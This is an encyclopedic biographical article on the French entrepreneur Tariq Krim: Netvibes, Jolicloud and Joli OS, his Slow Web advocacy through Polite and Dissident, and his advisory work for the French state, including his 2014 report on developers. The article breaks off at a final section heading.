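# Tariq Krim: from Netvibes and Jolicloud to advocacy of digital sovereignty

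## Who is Tariq Krim, and what was Netvibes?

Tariq Krim, born in Paris in 1972, is a French entrepreneur. In 2005 he founded Netvibes, a web page that people filled with news and services of their choice. He later co-founded the cloud computing company Jolicloud, advised French governments, and became a critic of France's dependence on American technology. His career is of interest partly because, before becoming a critic, he had used American money to build a product that competed with Yahoo and Google.

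Minitel was France's national online service of the 1980s and 1990s, which people used through a terminal on the telephone network. Web 2.0 was the industry's mid-2000s term for websites that behaved more like programs and let users add and rearrange content. A start page is a web page that a user sets to open first and fills with chosen news, mail and other services. A widget is a small self-contained module on a larger page, such as a weather box or the headlines of one newspaper.

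### From Minitel to music

The French state gave Minitel terminals away to replace the yellow pages, and some hobbyists worked out how to connect one to a home computer and run their own server. In *Indicative Portfolio*, Krim recalls doing this with a Commodore 64 in 1984, the year he turned 12. Profiles of him repeat the story with variations, though Krim is probably the source each time. According to a profile from The Economist that CFO carried in early 2007, he was writing Minitel software by the age of 12. According to Schonfeld and Borzo's *Web users feel the 'vibes'*, a 2006 article for the magazine Business 2.0, he hacked into the network to build a messaging program.

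Krim studied physics at the University of Paris VII, then engineering at the École nationale supérieure des télécommunications, a selective French grande école, and interned at the computer maker Sun Microsystems in America. In the 1990s he wrote about cyberculture for Radio Nova and its magazine, and covered the internet industry for the business daily La Tribune, first from Paris and later from California. By his own account, he stopped reporting in 1999 when he was interviewing an executive of an online music start-up in San Francisco and realised that he was "on the wrong side of the interview".

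That same year he started a music site, mptrois.com (later GenerationMP3), which reviewed music players from small makers and grew into a network of French music blogs. Krim says some people credited the site with holding down the iPod's market share in France. He gives no figures, and the site's effect would be hard to separate from that of prices and shops.

The music site led to policy work. In 2004 Krim wrote a study of peer-to-peer file sharing, in which people copy files directly from one another's computers, for Adami, the society that manages French performers' rights. The title presented file sharing as another business model for music, at a time when the record industry blamed it for the fall in CD sales. Krim reviewed existing research and concluded that file sharing had a limited effect on sales and that the main causes of the fall were structural, according to the abstract that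 Problèmes économiques printed in *Les industries culturelles à l'heure d'internet* (2005).

Krim distinguished two kinds of downloader. Free riders copied music instead of buying it, while samplers discovered artists by downloading and then bought more CDs than they otherwise would have. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of lost sales, because some downloads lead to purchases. Krim held that the record market depended on the balance between the two groups. A campaign text from another performers' society, on the site of Le Numéro Zéro, gives a typical list of the structural causes from the same period: people had finished replacing their vinyl with CDs, spending had moved to DVDs, pricing was incoherent, and labels had cut their marketing.

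Krim's assessment calls for caution because he was reviewing other people's studies for a body with a stake in the dispute. The balance he described also applied to 2004 and might not hold as file sharing spread. In the same issue of Problèmes économiques, Olivier Bomsel and Gilles Le Blanc took a much less relaxed view. They thought that mass copying undermined the economic basis of paying for culture at all, and they wanted internet users to pay for access in proportion to the files they sent out.

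In *About Me*, Krim dates his fight for digital sovereignty to when he saw his government defend closed music platforms instead of promoting MP3, a format created in Europe. Digital sovereignty means a country's ability to run its essential digital systems without depending on foreign companies or states. The connection is reasonable enough, because an MP3 file plays on any maker's device, while a closed platform ties the buyer to the seller's software. But he draws it in hindsight. The 2005 abstract is about record sales and who buys records, and it doesn't mention Europe or foreign control.

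### A page made from other sites

Krim had several blogs to watch and disliked clicking from one to the next, so he created Netvibes, a single page that showed the activity on all of them. It opened to the public in September 2005.

Sources differ slightly on who founded Netvibes. The company described itself as "Founded in 2005 by Tariq Krim" in a release announcing a new product for publishers, and again named him alone when he stepped down as chief executive in 2008. Some reference works add Florent Frémont, a developer and friend of Krim's. These accounts can both be right if founding the company is distinguished from creating the product. Krim is the company's founder of record, and Frémont helped him create the product.

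Netvibes drew its content from feeds, which are files in a standard format (RSS or Atom) in which websites list their latest items with links. When a user chose a feed, Netvibes displayed its headlines in a small box. The user could drag the box elsewhere on the page, change its length, hide its pictures or move it to another tab. The boxes updated automatically through a technique called Ajax, in which a script in the browser requests new data from the server in the background and redraws only the part that has changed, without reloading the whole page.

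vmagnin (2025), in *Netvibes.com au rancart, Pétrolette au rendez-vous*, describes the appeal after years of daily use. The example there is a tab called News, with feeds from newspapers of different political leanings and from several countries. No software ranks the headlines. The reader's eye runs over all of them and stops at whatever interests or surprises it, or in vmagnin's words (translated), "the algorithm is you". Around those boxes the same user could place a weather forecast, a notepad, a to-do list or a calendar straight from a menu, features that Walter Mossberg listed in a Wall Street Journal review quoted by Bialik, in *Netvibes May Give My Yahoo Run For Money*.

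Charlene Li, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Schonfeld and Borzo that Netvibes made customisation "brain-dead easy". But Martin Varsavsky, who had invested in the company, warned newcomers that they had to get through the first three minutes, ideally with a technical friend beside them.

Personalised pages existed before Netvibes. My Yahoo had more than 60 million users in September 2006, according to Schonfeld and Borzo. But it accepted only Yahoo's own e-mail, whereas a Netvibes page accepted e-mail from any provider. Eric Auchard, reporting for Reuters in 2007, gave the example of a page with Microsoft e-mail next to Yahoo photos and Google search. A portal like Yahoo gained by keeping people inside its own services, and Netvibes had hardly any services to keep them in.

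It is less clear how far ahead of its rivals Netvibes was, because reports conflict on whether it launched before Microsoft's page. Auchard wrote that Google and Microsoft launched their personalised pages later and built Netvibes features into them. A year earlier, VentureBeat's *Netvibes, the slick homepage company, raises $15 million* had reported that Microsoft's Live.com started more than a year before Netvibes and offered about 300 modules to Netvibes's 200. Krim's description of Netvibes as "one of the first personalized startpages using widgets" is safer than the company's repeated claim to be the pioneer.

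Users made much of the content on Netvibes. During the 2006 football World Cup, Krim thought of a module to track results, but before he could write himself a note about it, a French user had made one. Other users rushed to translate it into seven languages.

A widget let a publisher reach readers who never opened the publisher's home page. In February 2007 Krim announced a common programming interface for widgets. According to notes on his talk, *FOWA 07* (2007), developers would be able to offer their Netvibes widgets on other platforms too, including Google's and the Dashboard on Apple's Mac. That spring the company added Universes, public pages that an organisation or a celebrity could fill and publish. About 100 partners signed up initially, including CBS, CNN, The Washington Post and Les Echos. Readers could add the parts they wanted to their own pages. "People can decompose their newspapers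 and take the pieces for themselves," Krim told Auchard. This let readers bypass the front page, where a newspaper sells advertising and decides what matters, but Krim argued that publishers could no longer expect everyone to come to their sites and should spread their content over as many platforms as possible.

### Ten million users, and how to charge for them

Netvibes had 15,000 users on its first day. In March 2006 it raised a million dollars from individual investors, including Varsavsky, Marc Andreessen (co-founder of the browser company Netscape) and Pierre Chappaz (founder of the shopping comparison site Kelkoo). In August 2006 the venture capital firms Accel Partners and Index Ventures invested €12 million (about $15 million), with Accel leading. VentureBeat wrote that this was a lot of money for a company without a business model.

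The investors were paying for growth, but the growth figures are uncertain. In March 2006 Netvibes was said to have a million users. Readers of *Talking Netvibes*, a post by the technology journalist Om Malik, immediately doubted the figure, though at least two of them worked on competing start pages. Netvibes did not require registration. It gave each new visitor a page and a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a browser, so anyone who visited once could count as a user, and could count again after deleting the cookie. By September Krim was claiming five million active users, according to Malik's *Netvibes Five Million Users & Counting*.

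That same month Schonfeld and Borzo reported that Netvibes was adding a user about every three seconds and that Krim expected more than 15 million by the end of the year. That rate amounts to 28,800 users a day, or roughly three million between mid-September and New Year, which would have brought the total to about eight million, well short of Krim's forecast. The claim of 10 million users, which appeared in the press in early 2007, is consistent with the reported rate but not with the forecast.

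Fewer people kept using the page. Malik reported in *Quietly, Netvibes Grows Its Revenue* that in 2009 the company said it had just over three million monthly active users, many of whom used versions made for corporate clients. Some users may have left by then, but the 10 million figure is probably closer to the number of people who had ever tried Netvibes than to the number who used it regularly.

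None of this hurt Krim's reputation in 2007. Nicolas Sarkozy, then running for president, had cited him as an example of exceptional French talent, and Sarkozy's Socialist rival Ségolène Royal used Netvibes to distribute campaign news. That summer Krim also joined the TR35, an annual list of 35 innovators under 35 chosen by MIT's magazine Technology Review. The magazine announced its choices on 15 August 2007 in Technology Review's *The TR35* (2007), and the full list that Technology Review (2007) sent to the press includes both Krim and Mark Zuckerberg. Some biographies, such as re:publica's *Tariq Krim*, wrongly date the award to 2008, when he would have been too old for it. Krim also describes himself as the first French recipient in computing. That is harder to check, because the 2007 list includes a researcher at Supélec, a French engineering school, and the earlier lists would need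 checking too.

Krim refused to take ordinary web advertising, which he called "Advertising 1.0, in your face". He wanted sponsors to offer users something useful instead. A mobile phone company, for example, could promote itself by providing free text messages through a widget. Netvibes also had agreements to share revenue with firms such as eBay, though CFO noted that these were not yet bringing in much. It later introduced the Premium Universe, a white-label version of Netvibes that sat inside a client's own website under the client's brand. The customers for this product were the companies that ran those websites, including Les Echos and Le Figaro.

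### Departure, sale and closure

Chappaz, who had become co-chief executive, left in July 2007 after a dispute with Krim over the future of the company and of the Universes, according to *Netvibes Co-CEO Pierre Chappaz Leaves To Work On Wikio* (Chowdhry, 2007). At the end of May 2008, the company announced that Freddy Mini, its chief operating officer, would replace Krim, who would keep a seat on the board.

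Bloggers wrote that the investors had pushed Krim out. He denied it to The Next Web in *New Netvibes CEO responds to rumors* (2008), saying that everything was fine and that the company was making revenue and ready to grow. Krim now writes that he wanted to turn Netvibes into a social and mobile platform, that his business team and investors preferred the white-label product, and that he decided in April 2008 to leave and start Jolicloud. This later account is easier to believe because it matches what Netvibes did next, but it leaves unclear how freely he made the decision.

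Under Mini, the company sold its software to corporations for their internal networks and to advertising agencies for their clients' brand pages. It also earned between 50 and 75 cents each time a user installed a sponsored widget. Mini told Malik in 2009 that revenue had been a couple of million dollars but was on course to triple, and that the company expected to break even that year. Some of Malik's readers disliked the change. One thought Netvibes should have sold a premium version to the people who already loved it, and others replied that a start-up has to live on whatever customers will pay for. Krim's plan was never tried, so the disagreement can't be settled, but charging users would have been difficult because Google offered a similar page for free.

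On 9 February 2012 Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of 3D design software, announced that it had bought Netvibes. The companies did not disclose the terms (SiliconANGLE, *Netvibes Acquired by Dassault Systèmes*, 2012). Dassault Systèmes mainly wanted the corporate dashboards, which clients such as Coca-Cola and the US Department of Energy used to follow news and public opinion about themselves. The company said in its announcement, *Enriches 3D Experience Platform with ‘Information Intelligence Experiences’ for the Business World* (2012), that the free version had an audience of more than four million people a month.

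The free version lasted another 13 years. On 15 April 2025 users received an e-mail saying the site would close, and at noon on 2 June they lost access to their accounts. Netvibes attributed the decision to a new generation of products built around artificial intelligence, and said it would delete users' personal data. Dassault Systèmes still uses the name as a brand for business software.

Krim wanted all his products, starting with Netvibes, to let people leave easily with their data. In 2025, Netvibes users could export their tabs and feeds as a single file. One user, vmagnin, loaded this file into Pétrolette, a free program that does little more than show feeds in boxes. All the feeds transferred, but vmagnin had to set up each box again by hand.

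## What did Jolicloud try to build, and what did Krim mean by the Slow Web?

Krim left Netvibes in 2008. That summer he planned an "organic" laptop, with the greenest technology and fair-trade production, according to *Jolicloud* (2009), a blog post from the product's test phase. Web services would replace software that people had to buy. Krim travelled to meet manufacturers, then gave up the hardware and kept the operating system. Two young developers, Romain Huet and Tristan Groléat, joined him. Krim counts Huet as co-founder of the resulting company, Jolicloud.

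Jolicloud's operating system was for netbooks, the small, cheap, slow laptops that many people bought mainly to go online. Krim believed chips and operating systems set the price of a computer, according to The Next Web's *Tariq Krim from Jolicloud tells us why innovation is being stifled* (2011). A free operating system would remove one of those costs and, if it was light enough, keep old machines in use.

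Jolicloud raised $4.2 million from two European venture capital firms, Atomico Ventures and Mangrove Capital Partners. According to Jolicloud's *Press*, the company announced the funding on 8 July 2009, one day after Google announced a very similar operating system. Niklas Zennström, who founded Atomico and co-founded Skype, joined the board.

### What the user of an old netbook got

The company first called its operating system Jolicloud, after itself, then renamed it Joli OS in 2011. It was based on Ubuntu, a free Linux operating system. In *Jolicloud*, Belshaw describes trying a test version in August 2009 on a second-hand netbook that had cost £99 on eBay. Users could install the finished version alongside Windows on the same disk, or run it from a USB stick without changing Windows.

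A student's report, *DistOS-2011W Jolicloud* (2011), describes the process on a Dell laptop. The system needed at least 4 GB of disk space and, when first started, an internet connection so that the user could sign in to a Jolicloud account. The user then saw a screen of large icons, more like a smartphone's than a desktop computer's, and a catalogue of several hundred applications to add with one click.

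Some of these icons, such as those for Gmail and Facebook, were only links that opened the website in a window of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google bases Chrome. Others, such as the icon for a media player, started ordinary programs on the machine. Joli OS hid this difference, which most people had no reason to care about.

Jolicloud stored the user's list of applications and their settings online, so a second computer with Joli OS would show the same icons after the user signed in. Files stayed on the netbook unless the user put them in Dropbox, a separate file storage service. Programs from outside the catalogue didn't carry over either.

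The student had expected everything to follow the user from machine to machine, and at first found the system "an exercise in futility", little more than another way of looking at bookmarks. After a week or two, the student decided that Jolicloud was exactly that, and that this was the reason to keep using it. *Preview of Jolicloud* (2009) reprints a similar complaint from a CNET reviewer of the 2009 test version, who thought it was "downright cool" to find and manage applications in one place but said many of them were basically bookmarks. This was also a commercial problem, because a browser maker could easily offer synchronised bookmarks for free.

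The first full version also had faults. Computerworld's *Jolicloud 1.0, a Linux distro in progress* describes a media player that showed error messages when opened and a Google Chrome icon that started Chromium instead.

Krim returned to hardware in November 2010 with the Jolibook, a netbook made by Vye Computers that came with the system already installed. It had a 10.1-inch screen, 1 GB of memory and a lid covered in cartoons, and it was aimed at 15- to 25-year-olds, according to Engadget's *Jolicloud Jolibook review* (2010).

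Krim calls the Jolibook the first computer under €250 with its own web-based operating system, but Engadget's *Jolibook now on sale in the UK* (2010) gives a confirmed price of £279. That was about €325 at the time, and more than €250 even without British sales tax. Although the operating system was free, Expert Reviews' *Vye Jolibook review* (2011) warned that netbooks at a similar price were easier to use and came with Windows. Jolicloud's *Our products* says this limited edition sold out instantly, but not how many the company made.

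### Was Jolicloud ahead of Google?

Krim writes that Jolicloud pioneered features that are now standard on Chromebooks, the laptops that run Google's Chrome OS. The dates support his claim that Jolicloud came first.

| Step | Jolicloud | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First public view | Video of a test version, early June 2009 | Announcement of Chrome OS, 7 July 2009 |
| First full release | Version 1.0, July 2010 | First Chromebooks, June 2011 |
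| Laptop on sale | Jolibook, November 2010 | Chromebooks from Samsung and Acer, 15 June 2011 |

From the start, Jolicloud had the feature that matters most here, an account that restores a user's applications and settings on any machine. On 3 June 2009, UMPCPortal's *Jolicloud OS gets revealed* (2009) called online settings, synchronised between the owner's devices, one of the most interesting things in the demonstration. Google (2009) announced Chrome OS five weeks later and promised netbooks for the second half of 2010. It distributed a test laptop, the Cr-48, in 2010, but Chrome OS laptops did not reach the public until June 2011.

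gOS, an American version of Ubuntu that put Google's web applications on the desktop, preceded Jolicloud. It came out in November 2007, and Everex then used it on a small laptop called the CloudBook. Jolicloud's description of Joli OS as the first cloud operating system for netbooks therefore depends on a fairly narrow definition. Krim also mentions iPads, but Apple began selling the iPad in April 2010, before Jolicloud 1.0 or the Jolibook came out.

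Jolicloud's influence on Google is harder to show. The company claims in *Joli OS has been discontinued* that its system paved the way for Chrome OS. But Google was already talking to manufacturers when it announced Chrome OS, so the project was probably under way before Jolicloud's first public demonstration. Jolicloud's borrowing from Google is documented. Its test version displayed web applications with Prism, a tool from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. By August 2010 Jolicloud had replaced Prism with Google's browser technology, according to SiliconANGLE (2010).

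Google's main advantage over Jolicloud was distribution. Google's *A new kind of computer* (2011) announced sales in seven countries and a school subscription at $20 per user a month, which included laptops, support and a remote management console. *Chrome OS Notebooks Coming from Samsung, Acer June 15* (Boulton, 2011) reported a price of $429 for the basic Samsung Chromebook, about the same as a Jolibook. Jolicloud, which had 15 people in 2012, could hardly match Google's reach.

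### From the computer to the personal cloud

By the time Chromebooks went on sale, Jolicloud was already moving away from operating systems. In March 2011 the company began using the name Jolicloud for a web application, which it planned to offer in several browsers and on tablets, according to SiliconANGLE's *JoliCloud Changes Name, and Approach* (2011). In October it released the source code of Joli OS and announced a "personal cloud", one place online where people could reach their files and accounts at many services.

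Krim's reason was that people would own many devices over their lives. He cared about having "all the things that belong to me follow me into the future", as he put it in The Next Web's *This decade is the most important in the history of humanity* (2012). He expected people to put so much material online that they would forget what they had and where it was.

Jolicloud Me, which opened as a test version on 19 March 2012, was meant to solve this. Users signed up with a Facebook account, and the service filled a library with the photos, links, music and videos they had already posted there. They could then connect Instagram, Flickr, Twitter and other accounts. Jolicloud indexed everything by date, so one search covered all the accounts, and users could combine items from different services in a collection. The Next Web's *From cloud OS to personal cloud service, Jolicloud launches its iOS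 app* (2012) contrasts this with Apple's iCloud, which already had 125 million users but took its content from the user's device and couldn't import from social networks.

In March 2013 the company renamed the service Jolidrive and raised the number of connected services to 16. Users could now watch a video or edit a Google Drive document without leaving the page. They still couldn't move a file from one service to another, but Krim told The Next Web that this feature was "coming very soon" (*Jolicloud rebrands its unified cloud platform as Jolidrive*, 2013). It would have done the most to free people from any single provider. Jolidrive also depended on those providers, because it worked only as long as Facebook, Google and the rest let outside programs read their users' accounts.

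Krim announced the end of Joli OS in November 2013. The next product, Jolicloud 2, came three years after the Jolibook. It ran entirely in the browser, and the company designed it mainly for Google's Chrome and Chromebooks, according to finid (2013), in *Jolicloud 2 offers a one-stop shop*. AlternativeTo's *Jolicloud 2* lists it as a paid product. Jolicloud closed on 1 April 2016, and its farewell page gave no reason.

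The company says that people installed Joli OS on two million devices. This figure counts installations, so it presumably includes netbooks whose owners went back to Windows after a week. In April 2013, BetaNews' *Jolicloud update brings search, new services and more* still described the online service as "a hidden gem of sorts".

The $4.2 million, spread evenly from July 2009 to the closure, comes to about $52,000 a month, or less than $3,500 a month for each of the 15 people on the team in 2012. Jolicloud therefore probably had other income or shrank considerably before it closed. Free products from Google, Apple and Dropbox are the most likely reason it failed, though this is a guess.

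### The Slow Web

The Slow Web is the idea that online products should respect people's time and attention instead of competing for them. Krim expressed a similar idea in 2012, when he complained of services "trying to force people into shared social experience" and said that many things should only be personal. *Read Polite Toolbox* (Aldrich, 2020) excerpts a later, fuller version from the website of Polite, one of Krim's later ventures. Polite objected to advertising based on personal data, to algorithms whose workings users cannot see, and to the competition between large companies to keep people "engaged". Together, it argued, these had made people addicted to low-value content. It called the Slow Web the equivalent of "organic" for technology, a word Krim had used for his laptop in 2008.

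A free service that sells advertising earns more when people look at more pages, so it has a reason to design its service to keep them there longer and to collect data that helps predict what will hold each person's attention. Krim's remedy is to have members pay, so that the company doesn't need to show them advertisements or track them across the web. Polite also proposed a right to "non-manipulative design", which would rule out interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

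Krim writes that he coined the concept of the Slow Web but gives no date, and the phrase was in use by 2010. IndieWeb's *slow web* lists a post titled "The Slow Web" by the blogger Rebecca Blood from 23 June 2010, and an essay with the same title by the writer Jack Cheng from June 2012. Blood drew on the film critic Jim Emerson, who had written of a "Slow Internet", according to Slow Internet's *Inspiration*. By 6 September 2012, users of the discussion site MetaFilter were debating Cheng's essay under the heading *The Slow Web Movement*.

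Krim did not coin the phrase "Slow Web" unless he used it before June 2010. The speaker list of the 2023 FIC conference calls him the movement's "initiator", but Kinnernet Europe's biography calls him "one of the main advocates", which is easier to defend.

Cheng's version also differs from Krim's. Cheng cared mostly about rhythm, and wanted services to deliver something at the right moment instead of in a constant stream. In a passage reprinted in Radware's *The Slow Web* (2013), Cheng named homepages, inboxes and dashboards as typical of the Fast Web. By that standard Netvibes, a dashboard that updated all day, belonged to the Fast Web. Krim put more weight on who controls the data and who pays. That added to Cheng's idea, although Cheng had also noticed that page views mean advertising revenue.

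Cheng later lost confidence in the idea. In a 2016 note at the top of the essay *the slow web*, Cheng wrote that several of the services it had praised no longer existed, and that "a set of user-experience practices alone" could not solve such a complex problem. This objection applies less to Krim's version because it changes how the company earns money as well as how the product looks, but it then needs enough people who will pay.

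### Dissident and Polite

Krim tried to find those people through Dissident.ai and Polite. In 2019 the programme of Le Grand Barouf Numérique, a French conference, listed him as "Slow Web Activist and Founder of Dissident.ai". The names Dissident and Polite overlap in *Save the Internet*, Dissident's listing for a Firefox browser add-on, which describes Dissident as a Slow Web platform "for creative minds" but restricts the add-on to members of Polite.

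Members had an online Desktop for files and a Library for saved links and news feeds. Together, these resembled a private combination of Jolicloud and Netvibes. With the add-on, members could right-click on an image, document or video on any web page and save it to their own space in an open format. They could edit an image before saving it, or save a whole page as a picture.

According to Dissident's privacy policy, *Datenschutzerklärung für Save the Internet*, the company used cookies only to log people in and keep their sessions running, shared nothing with advertisers, and kept no personal information after a member deleted the account. The add-on sent Polite the address of a page only when the member used one of its functions, and it did not collect browsing history. But it needed permission to access data on every website, so members had to trust the company to keep its word.

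Jolicloud's terms had been much looser. A reader commenting under *Jolicloud* (Heilmann, 2011) quoted a clause giving the company a perpetual and irrevocable licence to reproduce, modify and publish any content people used. Online services often ask for broad rights to display users' files legally, and Jolicloud may have wanted nothing more. Still, the later rules were a clear improvement.

Polite was to be funded by its members, and the Firefox listing for its add-on includes a warning that some features may require payment, but no price. The listing shows two users and a last update on 8 September 2020. That count doesn't suggest a popular product, though it leaves out other browsers and members who never installed the add-on. Krim still appeared as founder of Polite at the FIC conference in April 2023. His current biography mentions neither Polite nor Dissident, so both are probably inactive,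 though he doesn't seem to have announced the end of either.

This evidence is discouraging for the Slow Web as a business, but it is thin. Jolicloud attracted a fair number of users to its free software, but there is no sign that enough of them would pay. Polite did charge, and there is little evidence that it found an audience. Without prices, membership figures or cancellation rates, there is no way to tell whether people tried Polite and decided it wasn't worth the money or never heard of it.

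## What did Krim do as an adviser to the French government?

While running Jolicloud, Krim advised French governments under Nicolas Sarkozy and then his Socialist successor, François Hollande. His main work for the state was a March 2014 report on French software developers. He now describes the mission behind it as key to the launch of La French Tech, the state's programme and label for promoting start-ups.

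### Net neutrality and the eG8

In 2010 Krim was one of six experts chosen to help the French government form a position on net neutrality, the principle that a network should carry all data in the same way, whoever sends it. Parliament had asked the government for a report, and the government set up the group on 24 February to assist it "in full independence", according to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. An annex to the government's *La neutralité de l'Internet* (2010) names Krim as a member, though it spells his first name "Tarik". The other members included Yochai Benkler of Harvard and Lynn St Amour, president of the Internet Society.

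The government concluded that an open internet was essential but that France had seen no major or repeated breaches. It planned to ask the telecoms regulator for guidelines on how operators may manage traffic. It had also held hearings, commissioned a study and consulted the public, so Krim's contribution can't be identified. In its conclusion, the government also wrote that a few large companies, mostly American, were capturing most of the value of online services, an idea Krim later made his main subject.

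Krim's part in the eG8 is harder to confirm. This forum brought internet executives to the Tuileries Gardens in Paris in May 2011, two days before the G8 summit in Deauville. According to Tariq Krim's *Official Bio*, he "helped create" it. DW (2011) reported that Sarkozy had requested the conference, and the advertising executive Maurice Lévy, who gave the opening speech, also credited the president with initiating it (Lévy, *Maurice Lévy Speech Opening the du e-G8*, 2011). Krim could still have helped with the programme or the guests, but his biography gives no details.

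### A council that could only advise

In January 2013, Hollande's government appointed Krim to the Conseil national du numérique (CNNum), or French Digital Council. The state had created the council by decree in April 2011 to give independent advice on how digital technology affects society and the economy. Its 30 unpaid members came from business, research, the media and civil society. One of them was Pascal Daloz, who ran strategy at Dassault Systèmes, which had bought Netvibes the year before.

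The council could publish an opinion on any digital question, at a minister's request or on its own initiative (Conseil national du numérique, 2014). It had no power to make rules or block them. The government could consult it on a draft law but did not have to. In December 2013, the council complained that there had been no proper consultation before a military planning bill that affected digital freedoms.

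Parliament's decisions sometimes matched the council's advice. In November 2013 the council objected to an article in a prostitution bill that would have allowed websites to be blocked without a judge's authorisation, and deputies removed the article at first reading. Other groups may well have objected too, so the removal doesn't show how much influence the council had.

Krim was one of the council's four vice-presidents. They and the president, Benoît Thieulin, formed a bureau that met every week, ran the council's daily business and represented it to ministers and officials. The activity report describes Krim's portfolio as ecosystems and innovation in one place and as ecosystems and international affairs in another. Krim himself used the second title. "Ecosystem" here means start-ups and the investors, schools and public bodies around them.

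In October 2013 Krim met German federal officials to discuss cloud computing and entrepreneurship. He also joined a working group, led by Thieulin, on the digital part of the trade agreement that the European Union and the United States were then negotiating. Over six months the group heard nearly 60 people, and on 20 March 2014 the council unanimously adopted an opinion on the subject.

Olivier Ezratty, a consultant who follows French start-ups, argued in a 2018 post on his blog Opinions Libres, *Comment faire évoluer la French Tech ?*, that the council had never really advised on entrepreneurship because it concentrated on regulation and social questions. The council's record in 2013 supports his view, since its main reports that year were on net neutrality, taxation and digital inclusion. Entrepreneurship was part of Krim's portfolio, but he did his most substantial work on it outside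 the council's official business.

The usual end date for Krim's term is 2016. On 22 February 2016 the council's new president, Mounir Mahjoubi, named four vice-presidents, and Krim was not among them. The press release from the Conseil national du numérique (2016) dates the previous council to 2012–2016, so 2016 is a reasonable date. But the release doesn't include Krim's departure date, and he may have stopped earlier.

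### From a map of talent to a list of names

Fleur Pellerin, the junior minister for small business, innovation and the digital economy, asked Krim to map France's digital talent. He called the mission his "Friday project", after the day when Jolicloud's staff could choose what to work on. His resulting report, *Les développeurs, un atout pour la France* ("Developers, an asset for France"), is dated 6 March 2014, and he handed it to Pellerin on 25 March.

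The mission changed as Krim met about 60 entrepreneurs, mostly from technology companies, and came to think he would be more useful identifying the French programmers behind important software. The public and policymakers had never heard of most of them. He stopped at about a hundred names, called the list subjective and incomplete, and invited other developers to add to it. Company bosses could appear only for code they had written themselves.

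Some of those listed had worked for American companies. Romain Guy, for example, was one of the main developers of Google's Android. Others had written free software that many companies used. Fabrice Bellard created FFmpeg, a set of video tools that Google built into its Chrome browser. The list also included founders, security specialists and pioneers such as Louis Pouzin, whose work on sending data in independent packets contributed to the internet's basic protocols.

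Krim used the list to argue that France's lack of large internet platforms could not be due to a shortage of talent. The list shows that French programmers contributed to important products, but it includes only successes and no comparison with Britain or Germany, so it can't show that France had an unusual amount of talent. Krim noted that nobody knew how many developers the country had. The list better supports his narrower point that France failed to make use of its developers, since many of those listed had built their careers in California.

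Krim wasn't a neutral judge. The list includes his Jolicloud colleague Romain Huet, and the report places his own companies, Netvibes and Jolicloud, among the most innovative created by French developers.

### Where the public money went

The entrepreneurs Krim met kept asking whether their companies' future lay in California, and whether they had been right to stay in France. American start-ups had a huge single-language market, far more venture capital and plenty of experienced founders to advise them. Krim thought public policy could offset some of these advantages, but he also thought French policy often favoured the wrong companies.

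Krim's main complaint was about the state's reliance on large industrial groups. After the war, France had built up its nuclear, oil, aviation and telecoms industries around a few big companies, with considerable success. According to Krim, the state then used the same method for software, giving large groups most of the public contracts and public research money for projects it considered essential. His example was Quaero, a project to develop an alternative search engine. Meanwhile, France was absent from the products other developers depend on, such as operating systems and browsers.

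This account of how the money could miss small companies is plausible, but Krim gives no figures for how much went to whom. He mentions Quaero only briefly and doesn't examine why it fell short. The search market was very hard to enter, so a small company with the same money might also have failed.

According to Krim, the state bought €40 billion of goods and services, or €80 billion including local authorities and hospitals, but detailed specifications and long tender procedures discouraged small companies from bidding. He also saw annual investment budgets as an obstacle, because they suited one-off purchases. Many start-ups sold software by subscription, or gave away a basic version and charged for extra features, and a public office might have no suitable budget line for either.

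The government had already set a target of 2% innovative purchasing by 2020, or about €1.6 billion if it applied to the whole €80 billion. Krim doubted this would work if officials waited for offers. He wanted them to publish a problem and hold a competition to solve it, as American federal agencies did through Challenge.gov.

In Krim's view, private and public investors had a similar bias toward business models that had already worked elsewhere and founders from the grandes écoles, especially business schools. Some entrepreneurs told him that they made their projects sound less disruptive to get meetings.

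### Six recommendations and a chief technology officer

Krim's first recommendation was to recognise the importance of developers. French employers often treated them as people who just followed instructions, and he wanted the administration to promote them to positions running digital projects. The state spent €3 billion developing and maintaining its information systems, and Krim criticised it for handing projects "blindly" to large service companies. The national audit office had also found that ministries relied on contractors for strategic work and could lose control of the resulting software.

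He also proposed a technology roadmap for ministries and public bodies. He wanted public websites to work well on phones, follow open web standards and provide programming interfaces that let other software use public data. School websites, for example, had a general design that dated from 1999 and made mobile use difficult. Krim compared the change to the administration's move from Minitel to the internet, which Prime Minister Lionel Jospin called for in 1997.

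The roadmap included a French version of GitHub, the American website where programmers store and share code. Ministries, local authorities and their partners would publish reusable components there, so that new projects didn't have to start from nothing. Krim also recommended cloud hosting but, notably for a future advocate of digital sovereignty, set no condition about who should own the cloud.

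On investment, Krim wanted 20% of funded projects to fall outside the usual criteria, which relied on a business plan and three- or five-year revenue forecasts. A start-up that builds an audience before looking for revenue, as Netvibes had done, would do badly under those criteria. He also favoured convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares at a company's next large funding round. They let investors provide money within weeks, before agreeing on the company's value. Krim did not explain how public funds should choose projects for the 20%, or how much failure they should accept.

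For training, Krim suggested short courses as well as engineering degrees, digital schools for young people who had dropped out of education, and an introduction to programming in primary school. He also proposed a work visa for foreign engineers and developers, aimed at people from countries such as China, Russia and India who couldn't get into the United States.

Krim called for a chief technology officer (CTO) at the highest level of the state to coordinate all this and to promote technology and code developed in France. The job would be very broad, because making ministries share software requires authority over their budgets, while promoting French technology is industrial policy. The report doesn't specify what powers the CTO would have.

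### A day in the press

Ezratty responded in detail in Opinions Libres' *Comment valoriser les développeurs ?* (2014). He thought Krim's report was probably the first of its kind to focus on the developer's job, but said that press coverage had lasted a day and no real debate had followed. He liked the visa and the idea of promoting developers, but called the first recommendation symbolic. He found it slightly paradoxical to ask for better training after praising French developers so highly, though he accepted there were too few of them. He pointed out that public funding had already improved and that France was Europe's second-largest venture capital market.

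Ezratty had been a developer before becoming marketing director of Microsoft France, and his main objection came from that experience. He thought France produced plenty of software but lacked teams that could turn it into products. Most developers worked for service companies, writing custom software for clients, which made them easy to replace. He thought France needed more people skilled in marketing and product management to raise developers' status.

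He gave the example of VLC, a French video player with more than a billion downloads that had created almost no direct wealth. This seriously weakens Krim's argument because it shows that a country can have excellent programmers and widely used software without producing large companies. Krim's procurement proposals would have helped start-ups find customers but did little about the skills Ezratty found missing.

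Mickaël Rémond, founder of the software company ProcessOne and one of the developers on the list, wrote that he was "very proud" to be included and welcomed the attention to software's role in the economy (Rémond, *ProcessOne Founder is named as one of 100 Key French Developers*).

### Did the mission launch La French Tech?

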